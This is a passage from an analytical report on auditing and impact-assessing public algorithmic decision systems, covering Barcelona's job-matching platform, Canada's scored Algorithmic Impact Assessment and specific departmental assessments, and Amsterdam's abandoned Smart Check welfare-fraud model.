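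Galdón-Clavell also made dozens of comparisons, including two sets of 20 sectors, and describes no correction for this. With the usual 5 per cent threshold, 20 tests will on average produce one false alarm if no real differences exist, though the main shortlisting gaps are too large to be explained this way. More seriously, the tests count entries rather than people, so a candidate whom analysts consider for 30 vacancies counts 30 times, although the 30 results probably depend on the same CV. This makes the findings look more certain than they are, especially for non-binary candidates, whose 285 entries could come from a few dozen people.

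Galdón-Clavell also has a commercial interest. Eticas, the author's organisation, sells audits of this kind, and the study recommends that deployers monitor fairness continuously with support from outside evaluators. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, Eticas is a partner in FINDHR, the EU project that funded the study. These ties are a good reason for somebody else to repeat the analysis, though they don't make the findings wrong, and few people without such an interest have the skills or access to do the work.

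The records are still good evidence that women reached fewer shortlists for full-time and mid-salary jobs. They are poor evidence about why.

### What the agency could not learn from its vendor

TalentClue did not give the agency or the auditors its matching rules, the weight it put on different signals, or the results of any fairness tests. They could not even tell whether the platform matched exact words or similar meanings.

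This could matter a great deal in Spanish, where many job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. If an analyst searched for *camarero* (waiter), a platform that looks for exact words would miss women who describe themselves as *camarera*. The analyst would see few women in the results and might conclude that few women wanted the work. A platform that looks for similar meanings would find people who used either form.

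A deployer in this position can measure a gap but cannot tell whether to change its keywords, retrain its analysts or find another supplier. It also cannot predict how an update will affect candidates. Talent Clue's *Our mission* says that the company joined a larger group, Beetween, in 2025 and is developing a more predictive platform with advanced AI. Results from 2017 to 2022 may be of little use in assessing that product.

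Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies make access to documentation, test results and operating data a condition of buying such a system. This is sensible because a customer has more bargaining power before it signs. But the agency could have learned a lot without the vendor's help. It could have searched for *camarero* and *camarera* and compared the lists, or entered pairs of invented profiles that differed only in sex. It could also have asked its analysts to write down their keywords, filters and reasons.

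The agency has since introduced rules for the first and last stages. Barcelona Activa's *Protocolo para la gestión de las ofertas*, its 2026 terms for employers, bans discriminatory vacancies and requires employers to report the result of each selection. An employer that does not report may lose the right to post new vacancies for three months. The rules do not cover what analysts and the platform do between those two stages.

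### Measuring effects after deployment

Tests before launch cannot settle how a system will treat people years later. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) explains that the data can change, users can adapt to the system's output, and people can find new uses for it. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (2026), Galdon Clavell and Magaard, one of whom wrote the Barcelona study, argue that evaluators should start with what happened to the people a system scored, flagged or advised, rather than with the model.

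Their most persuasive example is a government model in Latin America that scored 3.9 million children for risk. Its headline performance metric was 0.94, where 1 means the model ranks every case correctly. But at the threshold that triggered alerts, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. The developers also chose to predict separation because it was the easiest outcome to predict, although many children suffer serious harm without being separated. The headline metric did not reflect either problem. The institutions that commissioned the audit received it in 2020 and never published it.

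One objection to assessments based on measured effects is that they come too late for the first people affected. The women who missed shortlists in 2017 gained nothing from a study published in 2026. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers and regulators should decide before deployment what later evaluators will need to measure, because information that nobody collects at the time may be impossible to recover. For example, nobody can now find out which keywords Barcelona's analysts typed in 2017. Galdón-Clavell accepts that measuring effects should supplement earlier assessments and independent audits, not replace them.

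Galdon Clavell and Magaard want the budget for deploying a system to cover its evaluation. They report that their own evaluations in Africa, Asia and Latin America needed only small teams and modest budgets, but they give no amounts. They attribute the low cost partly to experience from several hundred earlier audits. They acknowledge that data on effects mostly does not exist, because developers have little incentive to collect it and deployers often lack the means.

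For an agency like Barcelona's, collecting the data could cost more than analysing it. The study's 497,000 entries are about 100,000 a year. If analysts spent one minute per entry recording why they had shortlisted or rejected the candidate, the work would take about 1,660 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. Choosing a reason from a short list would be faster, and the platform could log keywords and filters automatically if the contract required it.

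Even with good records, the small number of hirings would limit what the agency could learn each year. Barcelona Activa's *The Talent Management service promotes connections between companies and professionals in Barcelona* (2025) reports 973 hirings in 2024, an average of fewer than 50 in each of 20 sectors. A gap in one sector in one year could easily be due to chance, so the agency would have to combine several years of data or monitor shortlists, which include more people.

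European law adds another obstacle for characteristics such as ethnicity. WIDE+ (2025), reporting on a FINDHR conference, notes that the EU AI Act's exceptions for using sensitive data to reduce bias apply mainly to testing and validating a tool, not to monitoring it in use. FINDHR's researchers have experimented with multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a joint result without sharing their records. An agency could use it to learn the impact ratio for an ethnic group without learning any candidate's ethnicity.

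## Canada's scored questionnaire for government decisions

Canadian federal officials must estimate an automated decision system's effects before it starts, using a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Their answers are converted into points, and the total places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires the assessment. It is a set of binding rules from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run. The directive took effect in April 2019, and departments had a year to comply.

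### Which decisions the directive covers

The directive applies when a department uses software to make an administrative decision, or to help an official make one. Such decisions can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a benefit, admit a traveller or appoint someone to a public service job. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the software does not have to use AI. A fixed set of rules is in scope if it replaces or assists human judgement, but software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age, is not.

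A system that only scores or summarises applications is also in scope, even if an official makes the final decision. This is a better boundary than New York's, which lets an employer avoid an audit by giving the software's score slightly less weight than another factor.

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is out of scope because of the law that established it, and national security systems are exempt, although the secretariat encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they can. Systems from before April 2020 are also exempt unless a department significantly modifies them.

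### How the answers become a level

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, last updated in May 2026. The questions cover six areas.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what officials report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating; whether the programme serves disadvantaged groups |
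| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed the system; who is accountable for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs; how it uses protected characteristics |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and economic interests; how long they last |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Use of personal information; security classification |

The total is the raw impact score. The level depends on that score as a percentage of 169: up to 25 per cent is Level I (little to no impact), 26 to 50 per cent is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 per cent is Level III (high), and above 75 per cent is Level IV (very high).

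Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation. Consultation accounts for 10 of these points. The other 67 are for measures to protect data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, such as keeping an audit trail or giving people a way to challenge a decision. A department can deduct 15 per cent from its raw impact score if it earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, but gets no deduction if it earns less.

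The level determines what the department must do. The table gives the main requirements in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Gender-based Analysis Plus is the federal government's method for examining how a policy's effects vary by sex, age, disability, ethnicity and other characteristics.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
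|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public notice that software is involved | No | Yes | Yes, with documentation | Yes, with documentation |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, for any refusal | Individual, for any refusal | Individual, for any refusal |
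| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Approval to operate | None specified | None specified | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The government amended the directive in June 2025. The secretariat's earlier proposal, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement for a human decision at Levels III and IV. It added a public notice at Level I, and approval by an assistant deputy minister, a senior departmental official, at Levels I and II.

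### One mitigation point can change the level

Suppose a department's new system has a raw impact score of 92. That is 54 per cent of 169, so the system is at Level III. With enough mitigation points, the calculation becomes:

92 × 0.85 = 78.2

78.2 ÷ 169 = 46%

The system is now at Level II. A department needs at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80 per cent) to get the deduction, and there is no partial deduction below that. Under the 2023 requirements, a department with 62 points could let this software make final decisions, while one with 61 would need a human to make them.

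The deduction can lower a project with a raw score of 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II, and one with a raw score of 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III. A project with 88 per cent of all possible risk points could therefore avoid needing the Treasury Board's approval.

Rewarding mitigation makes some sense, since a department that tests its data and logs its decisions will probably make fewer mistakes and correct more of them. But the deduction depends only on the total mitigation score, so a department could score zero on consultation, make up for it with good record-keeping and other measures, and still pass the threshold with 62 of the remaining 67 points. It also seems wrong to let a department drop one of the most important safeguards, having a person make the decision, because its other safeguards are good.

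The secretariat says that carrying out the safeguards does not change a system's level. This is consistent with the deduction, which depends on the mitigation that officials report in the questionnaire. If a department adds safeguards later, it must complete a new assessment before they can count toward the deduction.

Officials who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for questions about risk it makes the system look safer. In an earlier version of the questionnaire, several answers were worth four points each, including "yes" to whether the system used data from multiple sources. If the team with 92 points had been unsure about three such questions and entered zero for each, its score would have been 80, or 47 per cent, and its system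 would have been at Level II without any deduction. Officials first complete the questionnaire at the start of a project, when they know least. It would be safer to give unknown risks the highest score until somebody finds out the answer.

### How departments keep the record

Departments complete the questionnaire twice, first at the beginning of the design phase, so they can plan the safeguards for their level, and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system they built. They publish the second version in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data. The first version can stay private, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether the assessment led a department to change its design.

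After launch, the department must review the assessment on a schedule it sets and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that are rated Level III or IV or have many clients. The Government of Canada's Open Government Portal shows when a department released and last modified each record. The immigration department released its record on a model for study permit extensions in November 2025 and modified it in March 2026. Readers cannot tell from the date alone whether officials reconsidered a risk or corrected a typing error.

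### An Employment Insurance model with 30 points

Employment Insurance pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. When an employer sends in new information about a claimant's past work, officials may have to recalculate the benefit. This has created about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and the number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning model for reducing the backlog, which predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the claims it expects to stay the same and prioritize the rest.

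This could help claimants as well as the department. Someone who is owed money may get it sooner if officials no longer spend time on claims that turn out to be correct. The danger is that the model will predict no change for a person who was underpaid. In its answer on economic interests, the department identifies this as the worst case but rates the impact on those interests as "little to no". It does not estimate how many people this would affect or how much money they would lose.

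The only performance figure is that the model accurately identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that the model finds 90 per cent of the claims that need no change. Suppose that, of 100,000 claims, 80,000 need no change, 10,000 were underpaid and 10,000 were overpaid. The model would correctly close 72,000 claims, but the rate would be 90 per cent whether it also closed 100 of the underpaid claims or 5,000. The figure could also mean that 90 per cent of the closed claims needed no change. If 80,000 claims were closed, 8,000 of them would have been closed wrongly, and a reader still couldn't tell how many of those were underpaid.

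The explanations are also thin. Officials gave the same paragraph, about easing the workload and focusing on important cases, in answer to six questions, including why the effects would be brief and reversible and why the system would have little effect on rights or on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. They used one sentence about reducing the inventory of claims to explain the effects on both people's health and ecosystems. The department also earned a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system unconnected to any other, which seems to contradict its report elsewhere that the model would interface with other IT systems.

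The system scored 30 risk points, 18 of them from questions about data. An earlier version of the secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* shows that the maximum was then 126, so the score was 24 per cent, which put the system at Level I. It earned 29 of 46 mitigation points, too few for a deduction. The department had consulted its own lawyers and privacy staff but nobody outside government, and had not carried out a Gender-based Analysis Plus of the data.

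The department answered "no" to the question of whether the stakes of the decisions were very high. In the same version of the questionnaire, "yes" was worth four points, which would have raised the score to 34, or 27 per cent, and put the system at Level II. The department would then have needed a peer review, a Gender-based Analysis Plus and a public notice. At Level I, it had to publish only a general explanation of how the system worked.

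The missing notice weakens one of the department's main safeguards. Officials recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it, but someone who doesn't know that software closed their claim has little reason to ask. The department also manually checks a random sample of claims for which the model predicts no change. These checks could show how many underpaid people the model misses, but the assessment doesn't report the number of checks or their results.

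### Work permit tools that can approve but not refuse

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) wrote a fuller assessment for two tools that sort work permit applications from people already in Canada. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), the tools use rules written by staff, with no machine learning. They can find a routine applicant eligible, but they cannot find anyone ineligible. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. In *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs*, IRCC tells applicants that officers assess all other applications in the usual way and may still approve them.

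These tools scored 52 of 126 points, or 41 per cent, which put them at Level II. They earned 35 mitigation points, two fewer than the deduction required, but the deduction would not have changed their level.

IRCC answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high, but rated the effects on rights, equality, health and economic interests as "little to no impact" on the grounds that the tools never refuse anyone. Designing a system so that it can only help an applicant is a good safeguard, but it doesn't settle what happens to applicants whom the tools classify as complex. IRCC doesn't give waiting times for these applicants or for those approved automatically, and it doesn't break down automatic approvals by nationality, sex or age. Its quality checks compare the tools' approvals with officers' judgements. They can catch an approval that an officer would not have given, but will miss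 eligible applicants whom the tools sent to an officer when they could have approved them.

IRCC also withholds the rules to protect the integrity of the immigration system, since some applicants could use them to tailor false information and get through. But on the questionnaire, IRCC answered "no" to the question of whether the algorithm will be "a (trade) secret", which earned no risk points. That answer may be correct if the question is only about commercial secrecy, but an applicant who wants to know why her case took longer still can't see the rules.

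Supporting documents can be more informative than the questionnaire. IRCC also published its Gender-based Analysis Plus for another tool, which handles work permits for an international youth programme. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Kaye's article for the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, quotes the immigration lawyer William Tao describing the publication as "unheard of". Lawyers learned from the document that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. Tao has criticised the assessment process, but IRCC's assessments are his main public source of information about systems that affect his clients.

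That tool also had a peer review, done by the data science team at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, according to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. The secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that the department that wants the system chooses the reviewers, who can come from elsewhere in the federal government. A second team of data scientists may well find technical mistakes, but it is less likely to know how a delayed permit affects an applicant.

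### What changed in the reviews

The secretariat originally had to review the directive every six months. It now does so every two years, and has completed four reviews. The first clarified the rules, and the second led to guidelines on interpreting them.

The third review, in 2022 and 2023, found larger gaps. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a report for the consultations, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies counted only five published assessments since 2019. They suggested several reasons: the rules applied only to newer systems, the pandemic had taken up departments' resources, and some institutions may not have known about the directive. The secretariat had not disciplined anyone for breaking the rules. Departments could also keep peer reviews private, and the directive did not protect federal employees from automated decisions about them, for example in hiring.

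The government amended the directive in April 2023. Departments now had to publish the assessment and at least a summary of any peer review before launch, and to test the model as well as the data for bias. New questions covered the reasons for automation and the effects on people with disabilities.

By 2024 departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them about IRCC systems. Kaye interviewed two of the officials responsible for the process, Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, who had also worked on the third review. Deshaies thought the assessments had improved over five years but varied in quality. IT departments had often written the early ones, and he suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights might be poorly equipped to write them. Both officials recommended using teams from several disciplines. Deshaies's team offers feedback and monthly meetings,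 which he said led to more robust assessments, but departments do not have to use them.

The fourth review led to the amendments of June 2025 and a longer questionnaire, with 65 risk questions instead of 51 and a maximum of ten points for consultation instead of two. Some of the additions proposed in the secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would have improved the Employment Insurance assessment. Under one, officials would rate the impact on people whom the system wrongly included or overlooked. Another was about whether the variables behind a decision could be proxies for protected characteristics. The proxy question is useful but covers only a system's inputs, whereas the poor proxy in the US care-management algorithm was its target.

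The same proposal would require a senior official to confirm to the secretariat before launch that the system complied with the directive. The secretariat would publish an annual summary. The proposal would also drop the duty to release the government's own source code, because no other federal rule still required this. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says the final amendments strengthened senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring.

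### A register of 409 systems

During the third review, stakeholders asked the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat for a public register of automated systems, and for assessments that were better and easier to find. The government published its first AI Register, which it calls an early version, in November 2025. The government compiled the entries from existing sources, including published assessments, replies to parliamentary questions and responses to access-to-information requests. Unlike the assessments, the register does not evaluate the systems' effects.

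*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the complete dataset from the register, which contains 409 systems in 42 institutions. The paper counted entries by characteristics such as the main users, the developer and the stage of development. It also coded the written descriptions, using a framework that distinguishes the algorithm from the bureaucratic procedures around it and from the discretion of the staff who use it. About 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use, to make the government more efficient.

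The register's descriptions focus on what the technology can do. Das and colleagues found that these descriptions systematically obscure the human judgement, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to operate the systems. In their view, this presents AI as a reliable tool and makes it harder to see that people might want to contest its decisions. They studied only the register, so their findings do not show that the departments lack training or procedures for handling doubtful cases.

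The 86 per cent figure could easily give false reassurance, because an internal system, like the Employment Insurance model, can still cost a member of the public money. The figure also does not show how many systems need an impact assessment, because that depends on whether a system contributes to an administrative decision.

No one seems to have published how many of the registered systems have an assessment. The ratio of 22 assessments to 409 systems, about 5 per cent, is a poor measure of compliance because the numbers are from different years, one assessment can cover two systems, and many of the 409 may be exempt. The government could make compliance easier to measure by adding two columns to the register, one for whether the directive applies and one for a link to the assessment. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* already has a column for the assessment of each tool.

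### Should impacts be scored with points?

Scoring has practical advantages. The same answers always produce the same level, although two teams may answer differently about the same system. Officials can complete a questionnaire without setting up a patient panel or collecting years of records, which may help explain why Canada's method is still in use while the NHS's planned assessment apparently never got beyond a trial. The levels also reserve the most expensive safeguards for the systems that seem to need them. A small department would struggle to find outside experts to review every simple tool, and reviews would probably become superficial if every system needed one.

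These advantages depend on honest and well-informed answers, but the people who answer usually want the system to go ahead, and a lower level means less work for them. Both departments described above chose the lowest rating for every question about the size of an impact. Some of those ratings may have been right. But Level I systems get no peer review, so a department that understates the risks enough to reach Level I also avoids the reviewers who might notice. The secretariat could reduce this problem cheaply by having someone else rescore a random sample of Level I assessments each year.

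The weights are harder to defend, because there is no sign that anyone has tested whether systems with higher scores do more harm. Kaye reports that the secretariat decides how many points a question is worth by judging its significance relative to the others, which is a reasonable starting point. Questions about data can add more points than questions about impact. A system with all 52 impact points and none in the other areas would score 31 per cent and be at Level II, while one with no impact points and the maximum everywhere else would score 69 per cent and be at Level III. Real systems are unlikely to be this extreme, but a severe effect on people can count for little when officials add it to everything else.

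The Australian tool avoids this by giving a system the rating of its worst category. An assessor could also rate each right separately, as some methods for the European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment do. Canada could keep its points but place any system with a "very high" impact on rights, health or economic interests at Level III or above, whatever its total. A department would then need a human decision and approval from its head, even if the data were simple and the paperwork excellent.

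Even with better weights, each assessment would cover only a small part of what happens to an applicant. IRCC's list of its technology includes tools that approve eligibility, assign applications to officers, help process them and protect the security of the immigration system. One person's application could pass through several of these tools, each with a moderate score, but the questionnaire does not score their combined effect on that person.

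## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2019 to 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model for bias, corrected it, consulted welfare recipients and outside experts, tried it on real applicants and then abandoned it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, which MIT Technology Review reported on with two other newsrooms.

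Amsterdam built the model itself, so unlike Barcelona's agency, it did not have to ask a vendor for information. The city was also unusually open, and complied at once with a request for documents and code, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by Lighthouse Reports, one of the newsrooms. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. But they largely matched the city's unpublished internal reports, and the journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the totals.

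### What the city hoped to improve

A caseworker checks each welfare application in Amsterdam and can send it to investigators. They may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the investigation can delay payment. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, says that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first check so that investigators would investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of cases.

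According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to repay the excess. An internal document projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The city was cautious because of a national scandal. In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents claiming childcare benefits. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

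### Fifteen inputs and a readable model

Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. This was a sensible start, although leaving out race had not protected Black patients from bias in the US care-management algorithm.

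The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from the inputs, so an employee could see, for instance, how much an applicant's savings raised the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on to further investigation.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It predicted whether city staff would judge an application "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group in those investigations, the model could wrongly give that group higher scores.

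### Four measures of fairness

A model can look fair by one measure and biased by another. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of Smart Check.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the whole group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags | 13.70% | 17.68% |
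| False positive rate | Share of people with nothing to investigate whom the model flags | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Share of the model's flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch nationality on every measure in the table except the false discovery rate, on which it disadvantaged Dutch applicants.

The city chose the false positive share because an investigation can hurt somebody who has done nothing wrong, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with the efficiency of the predictions. This choice puts the applicant's experience first, but the measure doesn't account for how many people in each group had done nothing wrong. The figures imply that 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. If the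 model had wrongly flagged 137 people per 1,000 in both groups, the city would have counted it as fair, although it would have flagged 34 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 26 per cent of the Dutch ones.

### What reweighting changed

In May 2022 the city's analysts examined how the first version of the model handled applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

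The analysts also tested the caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before automating a task. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data, making some past cases count more than others. In an invented example of a common method, the data contains 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of whom did. In the Western group, the developers count each of the 40 who deserved investigation as 1.25 cases and each of the other 60 as about 0.83. In the non-Western group, they count each of the 60 who deserved investigation as about 0.83 and each of the other 40 as 1.25. Each group now adds up to 50 cases that deserved investigation and 50 that did not.

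Nationality is still not an input. But if, for example, people with non-Western nationalities tend to have more addresses on file, the model will learn a weaker link between several addresses and problems, so having several addresses will raise an applicant's score by less.

On the past applications, this nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. In internal tests, the model also appeared 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the later pilot, took the results as permission to continue.

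The developers had corrected only for nationality. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the gap between full-time parents and other people grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against those in certain neighbourhoods.

When one group's applications have problems more often than another's, an imperfect model cannot satisfy every fairness measure at once. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. Reweighting gives developers no new information about applicants, so it mostly changes which applicants are affected by mistakes.

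### Reviewers approved, and recipients objected

The city carried out a data protection impact assessment, an AI impact assessment and a Dutch assessment of human rights and algorithms, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The city planned for one employee to check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another to investigate it and a third to make the decision. It also trained staff not to rely too heavily on the model. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project.

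The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates, advised the city on welfare and work. City staff first presented the model to its members in late 2021. "Everyone was against it," recalls Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member.

In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council told the city to stop. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, members thought treating age as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory, and they objected to the city's use of algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control. They also thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. That figure is plausible, since caseworkers flagged around 7 per cent of people and more than half of the investigations found nothing.

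The council had advised against having a model, but the developers responded by removing age and other variables, and carried on. Like the patients in the NHS's planned workshops, the council's members had no power to refuse. De Koning doubts that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. That may be true, but it does not answer the objection about proportionality, which depends on how many problems the city expected to find and how much finding them would burden applicants.

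Elected politicians had even less influence at this stage. The city council heard about the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it.

### What happened in live use

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. The city says it ran from April to August, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation.

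The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer. It was about as good as they were at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias also returned in the opposite direction.

| Who or what chose the applications | Wrong flags by nationality | Wrong flags by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More for Dutch applicants | More for women |
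| First model, past applications | 30% more likely for non-Dutch applicants | 14% more likely for men |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Almost equal | More for men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | More for Dutch applicants | 22% more likely for women |

The journalists also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The city replied that it had not tested for this in its own bias analysis.

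The city describes the pilot more favourably. It writes on openresearch.amsterdam that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is better supported, because they published the data behind it and the city gives no figures. But the comparison with caseworkers is uncertain in both accounts. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports, a partner in the same investigation, writes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' check, so the city could no longer compare the two.

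### Why the tests did not predict the pilot

Much of the over-flagging probably came from the training data. More than half of the past cases in it deserved investigation, while in ordinary work caseworkers flagged about 7 per cent of people. A hypothetical model might flag 60 per cent of applications with problems and 20 per cent of those without. Among 1,000 applications, half of them with problems, it would make 300 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so three-quarters of its flags would be correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 had problems, the same model would make 30 correct flags and 190 wrong ones. It would send 220 people to investigators, six out of seven of whom had done nothing wrong, while caseworkers would have sent about 70.

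The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the 0.56 threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The correction for nationality may have been too strong for 2023 applicants, if the links between nationality, the 15 inputs and mistakes in applications had changed since the earlier cases. But that would not explain why the gap between men and women also reversed, because nobody had reweighted the data by sex.

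Chance may have contributed to the gap between women and men. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 98 of the 800 women and 80 of the 800 men, or about 22 per cent more women than men. A model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least this large about 15 per cent of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people of each sex, that probability would be only about 3 per cent. At the original error rates, the city would have needed roughly 6,000 applications to have a four in five chance of detecting a real gap of that size. De Koning wanted another 12 months of testing, which might have provided enough.

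The measured bias may also reflect bias in employees' judgments. A flag counted as wrong only if an employee decided that the application did not deserve investigation. If employees were quicker to confirm suspicions about men and migrants, fewer flags against those groups would count as wrong, and the model would appear biased against women and Dutch nationals. The caseworkers' own results had the same pattern. Nothing published shows that this happened, but the city's tests could not rule it out. A better test would have investigators examine a random sample of applications without knowing the applicant's nationality or whether anyone had flagged the case.

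### Whether the assessment worked

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to stop. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown the model was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April.

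The assessment worked as a test of the model, because the city had decided what to measure, found that the model fell short and stopped before using it permanently. By its own rough estimate, the city had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. The pilot was decisive because officials relying only on the DPIA, the outside reviews and the tests on past data would have launched a system that flagged too many people. The public register still includes the city's pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally than current practice and judges applications better than staff. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but omits the pilot's results.

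The reason for stopping is weaker than the decision to stop. No test on 1,600 applications could prove that a model does not discriminate, and the caseworkers could not have met that standard either. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter from the city's executive about its algorithms in general, shows that the Amsterdam Court of Audit had raised this problem and recommended that the executive discuss with the city council how much certainty about bias to aim for. The executive promised proposals for the first half of 2024, too late for Smart Check. If the city had agreed beforehand on the largest gap it would accept, it could have calculated how long the pilot needed to be.

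In the same letter, the executive rejected a ban on algorithms and argued that a well-designed one can be less biased than staff. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the decision to stop returned applicants to caseworkers, whom the city had also found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff. One reason is that a model applies the same bias to every application, while caseworkers' biases vary. This is a reason to examine both, but the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process.

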